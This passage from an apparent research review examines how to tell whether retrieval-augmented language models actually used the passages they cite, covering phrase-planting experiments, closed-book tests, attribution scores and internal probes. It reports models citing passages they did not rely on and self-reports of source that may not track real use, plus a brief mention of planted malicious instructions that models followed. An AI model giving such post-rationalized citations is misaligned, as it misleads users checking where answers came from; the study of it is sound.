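In *MuninAI*, Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026) tested more directly whether answers depended on the documents. Their system, Munin, answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. They took questions that it answered correctly, removed the paper that contained the answer, and asked again. With network access turned off so that it couldn't find the paper elsewhere, Munin declined to answer about nine in ten of these questions when it ran on Qwen models, and about eight in ten when it ran on gpt-oss-20b.

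Most of its correct answers therefore depended on having the paper. But Munin must find a supporting sentence before it answers, so without the paper it should decline even if the underlying model knows the answer. On the main set of 199 questions, the model alone answered 38.7% correctly and the full system 87.4%, so the model could probably have answered some of the declined questions from memory or by guessing. The rule is useful to anyone who wants only answers that have a source. But because of it, the test can't show whether the model took the content from the paper or already knew it.

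None of these studies measures what share of a current model's supported answers came from memory, but the results from Abbas and colleagues allow a rough range for their 7-billion-parameter model. Without the passages, it could produce about half of just over 400 values, so memory could have supplied up to about half of its answers with the original passages. After the researchers changed the passages, it still gave the original value for about 8%. If it also relied on memory in those cases when the passages were unchanged, then at least 8% of its answers with the original passages came from memory. Other models and questions would have different limits.

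## Citations that point to passages the model did not rely on

When a model writes citations along with its answer, every passage it cites was in the prompt, so any of them could have contributed to the answer. But the model may instead have answered from memory and then cited a passage that agreed, which is called post-rationalization. The passage would support the answer either way, so researchers have looked for other signs of how models choose their citations.

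### Right and wrong reasons for citing a passage

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) is the published version of the paper that introduced citation faithfulness. It sorts the citations in the Berlin example by why the model made them. Citing the document that names Berlin as the capital is right for the right reason if the model took its answer from that document, and right for the wrong reason if it recalled the answer from memory. Citing the document about nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin" is wrong.

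Wallat and colleagues suspected that models sometimes find citations by matching words, as in the nightlife case. If so, a model might cite an unrelated passage just because it contains the words of the answer. Researchers can test this by adding those words to an unrelated passage.

### Planting a cited phrase in another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They gave it 1,444 questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. Following Cohere's prompt, the model first picked out the relevant passages, then chose which ones to cite. It then wrote an answer without citations and rewrote it with them. The passages were in the prompt from the start, so writing the uncited answer first doesn't show that the answer came from memory.

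Command R+ marks the exact words that each citation covers, usually a short phrase of about four tokens. The experiment used these phrases:

1. The model answered a question with citations. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it wrote "Carl Weathers [1, 2]".
2. The researchers copied the cited phrase, "Carl Weathers", to the end of another passage.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered passage in its prompt.
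4. If the new answer contained the same phrase, the researchers checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

In this example, the altered passage was about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. It mentioned neither *Rocky* nor Apollo Creed, but the model's new answer cited it along with passages [1] and [2].

The researchers planted phrases in three kinds of passage.

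| Passage that received the phrase | Phrases planted | Phrase appeared in the new answer | Model cited the altered passage | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, retrieved for another question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% |
| Cited for something else in the answer | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% |

Wallat and colleagues calculated the rates only from cases where the phrase appeared again, because a citation for a different statement can't be compared with the original citation.

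The published version reports the same three rates as the 2024 preprint and adds a check. If an altered passage contained enough information to answer the question, the model might have had a good reason to cite it. For each case where the model had cited an altered passage, the researchers therefore asked the question again with only that passage in the prompt. The model produced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, depending on the kind of passage. For the relevant but uncited passages, it produced the phrase in 57 of 273 cases, compared with 111 when it had all the passages it had originally cited.

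Wallat and colleagues expected almost no correct answers from the altered passages and many more from the cited ones. They conclude that most of the altered passages did not contain the claim, which seems right. The 57 cases are harder to interpret, because the model may have remembered the answer or taken the planted phrase as a hint. The figure of 111 is also surprisingly low, possibly because small changes to the prompt often changed the answer's wording.

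Wallat and colleagues also found that in 522 of about 1,430 answers, the model cited fewer passages than it had just chosen to cite. They see this as a reason to question its citations, but it is weaker evidence than the planting results, since a model might drop passages that its final answer didn't need.

### What the 57% figure measures

According to the abstract of the published paper, "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". The conclusion is worded more carefully, with post-rationalization found in "up to 57% of such insertions", which is closer to what the experiment measured. It measured how often the model cited a passage after researchers had planted a phrase in it.

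The 57% also comes from the kind of passage with the highest rate, and it leaves out the cases where the phrase didn't reappear. If we count all 702 planted phrases, the share falls to 39%. For random passages, it falls from 12% to 9%.

Even an average over every kind of passage wouldn't give the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. Suppose Model C gets every answer from a passage, then searches for a citation by matching words. It would cite planted passages very often. In ordinary use, though, the search would usually lead back to the passage it had read, so most of its citations would be faithful. The definition requires the passage to have affected the claim, regardless of why the model chose the marker.

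Now suppose Model D answers everything from memory and cites whichever passage best matches its answer in meaning. Planted phrases would not affect which passages it cites, so its planting rate would be zero even though none of its citations would be faithful. A high planting rate is also possible when most of a model's citations are faithful.

Command R+ cited about three passages per phrase on average, so it could cite an altered passage and still cite the others. In the *Rocky* example, it still cited passages [1] and [2], and may well have taken the name from one of them.

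### A reproduction with a control

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and changed several details. They instructed the model to end every sentence with exactly one citation. Because Qwen does not mark the words that a citation covers, they planted whichever four consecutive words of the sentence had the most letters in total. In the example about the Joker, these were "Heath Ledger plays the". They then found the sentence in the new answer that best matched the original sentence and checked which passage it cited.

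The researchers also kept the cases where the planted words did not appear in the new answer. The same four words reappeared in 60% to 74% of answers even when they had planted nothing, because the model had written those words the first time. Their reappearance therefore doesn't show that the planting had any effect.

The main improvement was a control. A model might have cited the altered passage anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan subtracted the rate at which it did so without the planted words:

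Attr = P(cite | planted) − P(cite | control)

For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is zero by design. Removing the planted words restores the original prompt, which produces the original answer again because the model always chose its most probable next token. The researchers had picked the passage because that answer did not cite it for the sentence in question.

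The test with a random passage also involved replacing one of the five retrieved passages with one from another question, so the control rate had to be measured. Together, this model and three others described below cited the replacement passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases without planted words. The table shows the rates for Qwen after subtracting the control rate.

| Dataset | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question |
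|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% (52 of 371) | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI, questions with many answers | 9.1% (29 of 319) | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% (64 of 433) | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth, web text | 2.9% (25 of 864) | 2.1% |

The control mattered most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When Khan and Bhuyan counted a citation anywhere in the new answer, the model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time after planting. On Natural Questions, it cited 58 of 69, or 84%. That looks like a very large effect, but the original answers had cited all 69, because the researchers had selected the passages for that reason. Subtracting the control gives

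84.1% − 100% = −15.9 percentage points

So the model was less likely to cite these passages after planting than before. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had taken the words from, the planted words did attract citations, at rates of 10.6% to 19.7%. Three of the four rates come from only 13 to 43 questions each, so only the lowest, for RAGTruth, is reasonably precise. Wallat and colleagues had also counted only citations for the original phrase, so this selection problem doesn't explain their 55%.

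Khan and Bhuyan summarise their main result as "roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful" on the Wikipedia-based datasets. This fits the rates for Natural Questions and HAGRID, though QAMPARI's is closer to one in eleven. But like the 57% figure, these rates measure how often a citation followed planted words, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. They vary by a factor of five between datasets. RAGTruth's passages come from the web and its answers are longer, but we can't tell from the study whether either difference explains RAGTruth's low rate.

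Neither study planted unrelated words for comparison, so part of the effect could come from adding any text to a relevant passage. Khan and Bhuyan always put the words at the end of a passage, where they may have been especially noticeable.

The researchers also acknowledge another explanation. They had instructed the model to use only the passages, and the altered passage now contained the words of its claim, so the model might have cited that passage to try to follow the instruction. That would be a poor reading of the passage, but it's a different problem from answering first and looking for a citation afterward. The researchers did not check by hand how often each explanation applied.

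### Why the two studies' rates differ

On Natural Questions, Wallat and colleagues found that the planted words attracted a citation to relevant, uncited passages in 57% of the cases they counted, while Khan and Bhuyan found a rate of only 14.0% for similar passages. For random passages, the two rates were much closer, at 12% and 10.8%. Any explanation of the gap should account for why it is so much larger for relevant passages.

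One likely reason is that Command R+ could add the altered passage to the ones it already cited, while Qwen could cite only one passage per sentence and had to drop its original citation to cite the altered passage. Command R+ may also have been especially likely to add a passage it had already identified as relevant. In Khan and Bhuyan's study, the altered passage only had to be one that the retriever had found and the model had not cited.

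The studies also planted different words. Wallat and colleagues used phrases that Command R+ had marked for citation, often the answer to the question, such as "Carl Weathers". Khan and Bhuyan used a four-word rule, so their planted words could be less important ones from the sentence. Discarding cases also raised the first study's rate, but counting all of them would lower it only to 39%.

Subtracting the control doesn't explain the difference, since the control rate for retrieved but uncited passages was zero. The models also differed in size and training, and neither study changed these features one at a time, so we can't tell how much each contributed.

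### Training models to give correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also examined whether training a model to find correct answers makes its citations more faithful. They tested three search agents, which are models trained to run searches and read the results before answering. The agents' developers had trained all three from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model mainly for final answers that matched a reference answer.

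The table shows how often planted words attracted a citation to a retrieved but uncited passage.

| Dataset | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

To compare an agent with the model it came from, the researchers calculated

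difference = Attr(agent) − Attr(original model)

A negative difference means the agent was less likely than the original model to follow planted words. For Search-R1 on Natural Questions, the difference was 12.8 − 14.0, or −1.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.9 to 4.2. The only statistically significant change in the twelve comparisons was for the worse, a 3.0-point rise in R-Search's rate on RAGTruth. That result is uncertain because R-Search did not differ significantly from the original model on any dataset when the researchers planted words in random passages.

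Khan and Bhuyan estimate that their study had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points. On Natural Questions, that is half the original model's rate, so the study could easily have missed a smaller improvement. On RAGTruth, the original rate was 2.9%, so an improvement of 7 points was impossible. But the estimates there were more precise, and they allow for an improvement of less than one point for Search-R1 and ReSearch.

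The lack of a clear improvement isn't surprising, because a model could cite the wrong passage and still receive full credit. The reward depended on the answer and, for R-Search, also on steps in the search, but never on which passage the model cited.

However, the test did not let the agents run searches, as their developers had trained them to do. They had to answer from five supplied passages in an unfamiliar format. Search-R1 declined to answer 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, so the two models' rates come from somewhat different questions. The test also did not include a version trained on the same data without reinforcement learning. The results are therefore weak evidence of how these agents cite sources when they can search.

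Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training, with a penalty whenever a citation follows the planted words. This could teach models not to cite by matching words. But a model like our Model D, which answers from memory and chooses citations by meaning, would receive no penalty. Passing the test therefore wouldn't guarantee that a model used the passages it cited.

### How a model decides to cite

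In the planting experiments, researchers use a model's answers to infer how it chooses its citations. Van Dort and Heuss looked inside the model instead. In the experiment on Uganda's capital, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one document and told the model to cite it only if it contained relevant information. After the model wrote "The capital of Uganda is Kampala", they recorded its preference between opening a citation with "[" and ending the sentence with a full stop.

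They measured this preference as the difference between the model's scores for the two tokens. They then used activation patching, which means copying activations between the run with the relevant document and the run with an irrelevant one. To see how much of the preference a copied activation restored, they calculated

score = (patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant)

where each term is the preference for "[" in that run. Suppose the preference is 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one. If copying an activation from the first run into the second raises the preference to 2, the score is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4), or 0.75. The copied activation has restored three-quarters of the difference.

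Copying the activation at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or remove the citation. Van Dort and Heuss traced this to a kind of name matching. An early part of the network processes "Uganda" in the document, which affects how the model represents the same name in the question. Later parts carry the result to the point where the model chooses between "[" and the full stop.

No single component controls whether the model cites a document. Corrupting one component in the middle layers removed more than 60% of the model's preference for citing, but restoring a single component there usually recovered only 10% to 30%. Van Dort and Heuss interpret this to mean that several conditions have to hold before the model cites, which would make citations easy to disrupt and hard to induce.

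Van Dort and Heuss report that the activation at the token "Kampala", the model's internal representation of the answer, was "not one of the most decisive drivers" of its decision to cite a document. They had expected it to play a central part, as it might if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there. They take this as a sign that the model may decide to cite without checking where the answer came from.

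The evidence for this is mixed. Van Dort and Heuss also found that late layers gather information at the final answer token, and they describe a correct answer token as necessary but not sufficient for a citation. The answer therefore seems to matter, but the experiment shows more clearly that the model won't cite a document unless earlier parts of the network have also marked it as relevant.

The design may also have encouraged name matching. The relevant document was about Uganda, and the irrelevant one was a similar sentence about something else, so the model could tell them apart just by matching the name. A harder test would use a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. If the model still cited it for "Kampala", that would be stronger evidence that it relies on the name alone.

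The researchers tested the same components on HotpotQA, with several documents in the prompt. Strengthening the components by a fifth raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%. The model still almost always failed, so these components probably have more influence on whether it cites anything than on which documents it cites.

### Citations without planted words

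Planted words are an artificial difficulty, and models often cite the right passage when there are none. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gave 18 models about 20 documents per question and recorded which ones they cited. Buchmann and Gurevych already knew which documents contained the evidence, so they didn't need an automatic check of whether the cited documents supported the answer.

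When a single document contained the answer, nearly all models with at least 3 billion parameters cited it more than 95% of the time. They did worse when they had to combine documents. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require two to four steps of reasoning, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents and Llama 3.1 8B cited 54%. All of these figures count only questions the models answered correctly.

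One example asks when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Document 2 identifies the capital as Kinshasa, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004, so a complete citation includes both. But models were more likely to cite the document that contained the answer word for word, here document 4, than the documents needed for earlier steps. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that this exact match draws the model's attention away from the other evidence. That fits the planting results, because a model that relies on matching words would easily miss a document that doesn't contain the answer.

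Some of the missing citations may accurately reflect where the information came from. A model could easily know that Kinshasa is the capital and need document 4 only for the date, in which case citing document 4 alone would correctly show which passage it used. Buchmann and Gurevych count this as a failure because they want readers to be able to check every step, so they require a citation even for facts the model already knows. Similarly, the high scores on simple questions show that models can find the supporting document, but Model D could do that without using the document to answer.

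### Asking the model where its answer came from

Instead of relying on a citation, a user could ask the model whether its answer came from the document or from its own knowledge. *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) tested how four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answer this question for simple facts, such as the capital of France.

As a model processes text, it stores intermediate results for each token and uses them to process later tokens. Afendulev and colleagues edited these results after the model had answered but before asking it where the answer came from. In one test, the document stated that France's capital was Tokyo, and the model answered "Tokyo", as its instructions required. The researchers then replaced the stored results for the document with those for an irrelevant document. The model could quote the new document, but it still reported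 that its answer had come from the document.

They also tried the reverse. After a model had answered "Paris" with an irrelevant document in its prompt, they replaced that document with one naming Paris as the capital. The model still reported that the answer had come from its own knowledge. In the main tests, replacing the document never changed any model's report.

The report did change when the researchers copied the stored results for the question and answer between two runs. Both runs had produced "Paris", one with a supporting document and one without. The model then always gave the report from the run that supplied the stored results. This suggests that its report depended on information left over from answering the question, rather than on a new search of the document for something that matched its answer.

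This result is compatible with the finding that citations follow planted words, although the two seem to contrast. Khan and Bhuyan planted words before the model answered, so the words could affect everything it computed afterward. Afendulev and colleagues changed the document only after the answer was complete.

Afendulev and colleagues' results also don't show that a model's report is reliable. They kept only runs where the model had given the report they expected. When a document named Paris as the capital, they expected the model to credit the document, although the model also knew the answer and might have recalled it instead. The stored information could therefore record only that a relevant document was present, not that the model had used it. They say their experiments can't separate these two possibilities.

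The researchers did find some connection between the report and the source of the answer. When a document contained a false answer, they altered the model's stored results while it was still answering, in the direction associated with having no relevant document. The answer switched from the document's value to the remembered one in 71% of cases for one model and 51% for another, even though the model had been instructed to use the document. So the information behind the report overlaps with whatever helps the model choose between its sources, at least when they conflict.

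### A wrong citation and the source of the answer

In the Joker example, the citation moved from the passage about Heath Ledger to the Batman cartoon passage, although the Ledger passage still contained the answer. The model may have read the answer in the Ledger passage but cited the cartoon passage, or it may have recalled the answer from training. In either case, it would produce the same sentence with the same wrong citation.

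Khan and Bhuyan say the model knew the answer, but their experiment didn't test this. Neither planting study asked the questions closed-book or changed the passage that contained the answer. The results show that planted words can attract a citation, so citation markers are an unreliable guide to where an answer came from. But the results don't show that the answer came from memory, as post-rationalization would require.

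A careful support check would also reject many of the citations to altered passages. The Batman passage ends with "Heath Ledger plays the", which doesn't establish that Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The first citation, to the Ledger passage, would pass the check. To find out whether the model relied on that passage, we would need to change the passage's claim about who played the Joker and see whether the answer changes too.

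## Testing whether a passage was used

Researchers test whether a model used a passage by changing its content, withholding it, scoring how much each sentence contributed to the answer, or examining the model's internal computation. These tests are easier to interpret if we first find out what the model can answer from memory.

### Asking the question without passages

A closed-book run, in which the model answers without the passage, shows whether it could have answered from memory, but not whether it did. If the model can't give the answer in a fair closed-book test, the passage is more likely to be the source.

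Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Abstain?*, gave each of four models about 69,000 questions twice, once closed-book and once with a passage. They sorted the questions into four groups, depending on whether the model was right both times, only from memory, only with the passage, or neither time. They wanted a system that picks the more reliable answer, and such a system can use either answer when both are right. But those are the questions where it is hardest to tell where the answer came from.

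A model can answer many questions correctly both with and without a passage. On one set of trivia questions, Llama 3.1 8B was right 80.8% of the time without a passage and 57.1% of the time with one. It must therefore have been right both times on at least 37.9% of the questions, even though the researchers had chosen datasets in which passages often conflict with the model's memory.

A badly worded prompt can stop a model from giving answers it could produce without a passage. Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, gave six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google 125 questions with facts from a knowledge graph, a database of short statements such as "Sungkyunkwan University, country, South Korea". A strict prompt required the models to answer "using only the provided facts" and to list the ones they used. When Canedo replaced the facts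 with "No facts are available", the models' average F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answers from 0 to 1, was 0.035 with the strict prompt and 0.299 with a permissive prompt that asked for an answer to the best of the model's knowledge.

The models could recall far more answers than they gave under the strict prompt. The first score alone is therefore not good evidence that they knew almost none of the answers, or that nearly every correct answer came from the facts in the prompt. The instruction to use only those facts may not explain the whole difference in scores, since the strict prompt also required a fixed format with evidence that the models didn't have.

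This problem affected one of Canedo's own results. An early comparison used the strict prompt with facts and the permissive prompt without them. The facts appeared to lower F1 by 0.338 on questions that needed four steps of reasoning. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the facts raised F1 by 0.147, but there were only 12 such questions and the gain could be due to chance. Canedo retracted the original finding and recommends using the same prompt in both conditions.

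That is good advice for measuring how much the facts improve a model's answers under a particular prompt. But a strict prompt with no facts is a poor test of memory, because it instructs the model not to use its memory. To test what a model can recall, we need a closed-book prompt that allows recall, even if the system's normal prompt forbids it.

A permissive closed-book run can predict which questions a model will still answer when the facts it is given are no help. In another test, Canedo gave the models facts that belonged to a different question and allowed them to use their own knowledge. Their F1 was 0.551 on questions they could already answer without facts and 0.006 on questions they couldn't.

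Even so, a closed-book run can miss a weak memory. Fouilhé and colleagues found that some small models almost never named the correct author of a book or founder of a company. The researchers then compared the probability a model gave to the correct name with the probability it gave to a random wrong one. For every kind of fact, every model gave the correct name the higher probability at least half the time. Guessing would also be right half the time, so the lowest scores are little evidence of memory. But a model's memory could be too weak to produce a name unaided and still strong enough to help it pick the name out of a passage.

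It is therefore safer to ask the model in several ways. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) used three prompt formats and counted a name as known if the model gave it in response to any of them. This rule will sometimes count a lucky guess as knowledge, but that is better than missing something the model knows if we are looking for answers it couldn't have produced from memory.

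### Removing or altering the passage

To test a single passage, we can remove only that passage and ask again. If the answer changes, the passage made a difference, though perhaps only by prompting the model to answer from memory. If the answer stays the same, the model may have ignored the passage, found the same fact in another one, or been able to recall it.

As we saw with Model A, removing the passage doesn't show whether the model used it if the model would give the same answer from memory. Altering the passage is also inconclusive. If A answers 1996 after the date in the passage is changed to 1996, it took that year from the passage. But it may answer from memory when the passage and its memory agree, and use the passage only when they conflict.

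Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, produced 99,094 altered examples with a program that finds the name, date or number that answers a question and replaces it throughout the passage with another of the same type and similar length. In one example, the Virgin Mary appears at Lourdes to Kiyomori instead of Saint Bernadette Soubirous. A model that answers "Kiyomori" has clearly used the altered passage, while one that answers "Saint Bernadette" has probably relied on what it learned in training.

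Some alterations are implausible, which makes the second kind of answer harder to interpret. The program changed the birthplace of the actor David Soul from Chicago to "Amritsar, Illinois". A model that still answered "Chicago" might not have used the passage at all, or it might have processed the passage but discounted it because Amritsar is not in Illinois. The model might well have relied on the original passage, which had no such mistake.

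The replacement can also leave a copy of the original answer in the passage. Ju and colleagues print an example with "Sri Lanka" as the new answer, but the passage still says that the rufiyaa is the currency of the Maldives. A model that read this passage correctly would answer "Maldives", and the test would wrongly count the answer as coming from memory. The researchers automatically checked 200 examples and found no leftover originals, but all 200 were based on SQuAD, and this one comes from TriviaQA.

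Ju and colleagues argue that we can only tell whether a model follows its context when that context contradicts the model's memory. Brink and colleagues object that such tests confuse which source a model used with which one it prefers when the two disagree. The objection is fair, but anyone who can see only the model's answers still needs a contradiction to tell the sources apart.

Another option is to use invented facts, as Liu and colleagues did. *MemoReason* (2026) also compares factual and fictitious versions of the same tasks. When asked to extract an answer from a document, all nine models did worse with the fictitious version, six of them significantly. This suggests that familiarity with the real facts helped them, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't show that they copied any particular answer from memory.

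### Scoring how much each sentence contributed

Instead of removing one passage at a time, context attribution methods estimate how much each part of the prompt contributed to a response. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes a random selection of sentences and calculates how probable the original response is with the remaining ones. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in. After 32 such runs, it fits the formula

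logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where p is the probability of the original response, logit(p) is log[p / (1 − p)], and v_i is 1 if sentence i stayed in and 0 if it didn't. The constant b is the baseline, and the weight w_i is the sentence's score. The fitting method sets many of the weights to zero, because a response usually depends on only a few sentences. This is why 32 runs can be enough even when the context has almost a hundred sentences.

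In our earlier example, Model A gave "1995" a probability of 0.98 with the accession passage and 0.90 without it, while Model B gave it 0.98 and 0.05. If no other sentence mattered, the accession sentence would score about 1.7 for Model A and 6.8 for Model B.

A high score means the response became less probable when the sentence was removed. ContextCite is good at finding such sentences, especially when the model could hardly have produced the response without them. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted malicious instructions in the context and the model followed them, ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score more than 95% of the time.

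A low score could mean that the sentence is irrelevant, that the model had already learned the information in training, or that other sentences repeat it. If five passages each give the year in one sentence, only about one run in 32 will happen to remove all five, so ContextCite will rarely test what the model writes when the year is missing.

A passage's score for one statement can also miss what the passage contributed through an earlier statement. Suppose a model reads in a passage that someone was born in 1990 and writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." When ContextCite scores the second sentence, it leaves the first in place, so the model can still work out the age without the passage. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that the passage may then get a low score for the age, even though the age depends on it indirectly.

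*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes between the contribution of a passage's text and the contribution of the knowledge it carries. The text contributes if removing it changes the response. The knowledge contributes if it helps the model answer correctly, whether the model gets it from the prompt or from its weights. Removing the text therefore removes the knowledge too, unless the weights also contain it.

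They tested whether attribution scores could separate the two sources. They fine-tuned three models on one collection of cybersecurity documents and held out a second collection. They then built a prompt for each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, with three passages from each collection in random order, so they knew which passages in each prompt the models had been trained on.

Trinh and colleagues used ContextCite and three other methods to score the passages. They treated a low score as a sign that the model already had the information in its weights, and a high score as a sign that it depended on the prompt. For this test, they kept only questions that the model answered correctly without passages after the fine-tuning but not before. Guessing would label half the passages correctly, and the best combination of method and model labeled 52% correctly.

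However, these labels record whether a passage was in the training documents, not whether the model recalled its content when answering. All six passages were also in the prompt, where the model could have read any of them. If it had read all six there, a method that correctly traced every passage to the prompt would still have scored only 50%. The result shows that the scores can't identify which passages a model was trained on, but it doesn't measure how often they are wrong about where an answer came from.

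Comparing the scores before and after the fine-tuning gives better evidence that prior knowledge affects them. ContextCite and the two other methods based on the response's probability generally gave lower scores after the models had learned the material. They also ranked the passages differently, with agreement between the two rankings of 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The passages and questions were the same both times, so a passage's score depends partly on what the model already knows.

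### Looking inside the model

Other methods use the model's internal computation. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, developed one called MIRAGE, which works in two steps. For each token in an answer, it first compares the model's predictions with and without the retrieved documents, keeping the earlier part of the answer the same:

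m_i = KL(P_with ‖ P_without)

Here P_with and P_without are the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token, and KL is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. If we treat "1995" and "anything else" as the only two options, the year scores about 0.05 for Model A and 2.84 for Model B. MIRAGE selects tokens with high enough scores, often by comparing each score with those of the other tokens in the same answer.

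For each selected token, MIRAGE then finds the token the model would have chosen without the documents. It measures how strongly each word in the documents affects the difference between the two tokens' probabilities, and cites the documents with the most influential words. This is more precise than citing documents for a whole sentence, because it can link a single date to a single document.

But MIRAGE has trouble with known facts for the same reason that removal does. Model A would generate "1995" with or without the passage, so the year may not pass the first step. If it did, the second step would compare "1995" with itself, and there would be no difference to explain. A missing citation therefore doesn't show that A answered without using the passage.

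Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human labels on answers in five languages. Without any labelled examples to set its threshold, MIRAGE matched the labels 83.4% of the time, about as often as an entailment model using machine translations. However, the annotators had judged whether a document supported the answer. If a model recalled an answer without using a document that supported it, a perfect test of use would not match the label, so this comparison can't show how well MIRAGE detects use.

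One of the researchers' examples has a similar problem. A model wrote that entering a code on a keypad prevents false alarms, but according to the document, the code stops the siren after an accidental trigger. MIRAGE did not cite the document, and Qi and colleagues count this as correct because the document doesn't support the answer. But the model may have used the document and misread it. Qi and colleagues note that the results depend on how MIRAGE measures each word's influence, and that they tested no model with more than 7 billion parameters.

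Yu and colleagues looked for traces of memory in a model's hidden states, the activations in each layer of the network. They used 250 Wikipedia passages for each of nine models. Half came from before March 2017 and served as passages the model had probably been trained on, and half came from after February 2018 and served as passages it hadn't. The researchers ran the model with and without each passage, and calculated

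shift = (h_with − h_without) · v

for selected layers, where h is the hidden state at the last token and v is a direction in which these differences tend to vary. This gave one number per layer. A simple classifier then used these numbers, along with some measures of how the outputs and token probabilities changed, to predict which group the passage belonged to.

Its AUC, on the same scale as AUROC earlier, ranged from 0.71 to 0.95. Baselines that use only how probable the model finds the passage's text reached 0.55 to 0.60. These baselines had less information because they didn't compare the two runs. But when the researchers used only the changes in outputs and token probabilities between runs, the average AUC was still about 0.58, so most of the useful information was in the hidden states.

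Yu and colleagues say that their method detects whether a model has seen a document before but does not establish the source of a given answer, since a model may still read a document it was trained on. To test use with this method, they would need cases where they know which source the model used.

Even the evidence for exposure is uncertain. All nine models belong to families released in 2024, so their training data probably included some Wikipedia text written after February 2018. The two groups also differ in age, which the classifier may have detected. When the researchers matched the groups by topic, the results mostly held up, but the difference in age remained. On another benchmark, MIMIR, the AUC was between 0.48 and 0.55, which is no better than guessing.

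Brink and colleagues came closer to testing whether a passage was used by training a classifier on cases where only one source was available. If a model could recall a name, they removed it from the passage, so the model had to use its memory. If the model couldn't recall the name, they left it in, so the model had to read it. The classifier learned to distinguish the two cases using the model's hidden states as it answered, and reached an F1 of up to 0.96 on new examples from the same dataset.

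They also applied a version of the classifier to questions that a model could answer from either the passage or its memory. The classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the passage, which fits the evidence that models usually follow relevant passages. But nobody knows the true source of those answers, so we can't check this figure as we can check results on cases with only one source.

The classifier may also have simply learned to detect whether the model was repeating a name from the prompt. In the training examples, the answer appeared in the prompt only when the model had to read it there rather than recall it. To test this, Brink and colleagues put the correct answer in an unrelated context that gave the model no reason to choose it. The main classifier's score fell to 0.724, while a more complex one scored 0.541, close to guessing. So the main classifier detects more than repetition,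 but repetition still causes errors fairly often. Using the classifier also requires access to the model's hidden states, which users of most commercial models don't have.

Researchers can also alter a model's internal states to push it towards its context or its memory. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) points out that such a change can switch the answer even if the unaltered model does not use those states to choose between the two.

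### Which results show that the model used the passage

No single test covers every case, but a closed-book run and a run with an altered passage work well together. Suppose a model wrote "1995" with the accession passage in its prompt. We first ask the question closed-book in several ways, with prompts that let the model answer from memory. We then change the year to 1996 in every passage that gives it and ask the original question again.

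| Closed-book answer | Answer with altered passages | What we can conclude about the original "1995" |
|---|---|---|
| Never 1995 | 1996 | The model took the year from the passages. |
| 1995 | 1996 | The model follows the passages when they conflict with its memory, but either could have supplied the year. |
| 1995 | 1995 | The year probably came from memory, unless the model rejected the change as a mistake. |
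| Never 1995 | 1995 | The closed-book run may have missed a memory, or we may have missed a copy of the original year. |

The first row gives the clearest evidence that the model used the passages. We didn't find the year in its memory, and its answer changed to match the new year. The evidence would be stronger if we tried several years and the answer matched each one, since a lucky guess could explain one match but not a series. If more than one passage gives the year, we still have to find out which one the model used. Removing them one at a time may not help, because any remaining copy could be enough. We would need to test each passage alone in the prompt or give each one a different year.

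A high ContextCite score or a MIRAGE citation can add to this evidence by identifying the sentence that made the answer more probable. Neither can replace the closed-book run, because a sentence can raise the probability of an answer the model would have given anyway. A low score or a missing citation shouldn't override the result in the first row, because repetition can hide a sentence's effect.

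A model may recall a fact in some runs but not in others. Suppose it gives the correct year in 3 out of 10 closed-book runs and in all 10 runs with the passage. The passage made the correct answer more likely, because without it the model would probably have failed about seven times in ten. But we can't tell which of the 10 correct answers the model would have given anyway.

If a model always gives the right year closed-book, we can't determine from these tests where it got the year in its original answer, but we may still be able to trace another detail in the same sentence. Suppose Model A gives the right year closed-book but never the day or month. With the passage, it writes "1 January 1995", and when we change the date in the passage to 1 March 1995, it writes that instead. We can then say that Model A took the day and month from the passage, while the year could have come from either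 the passage or its training.

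## What an audit can conclude from support scores

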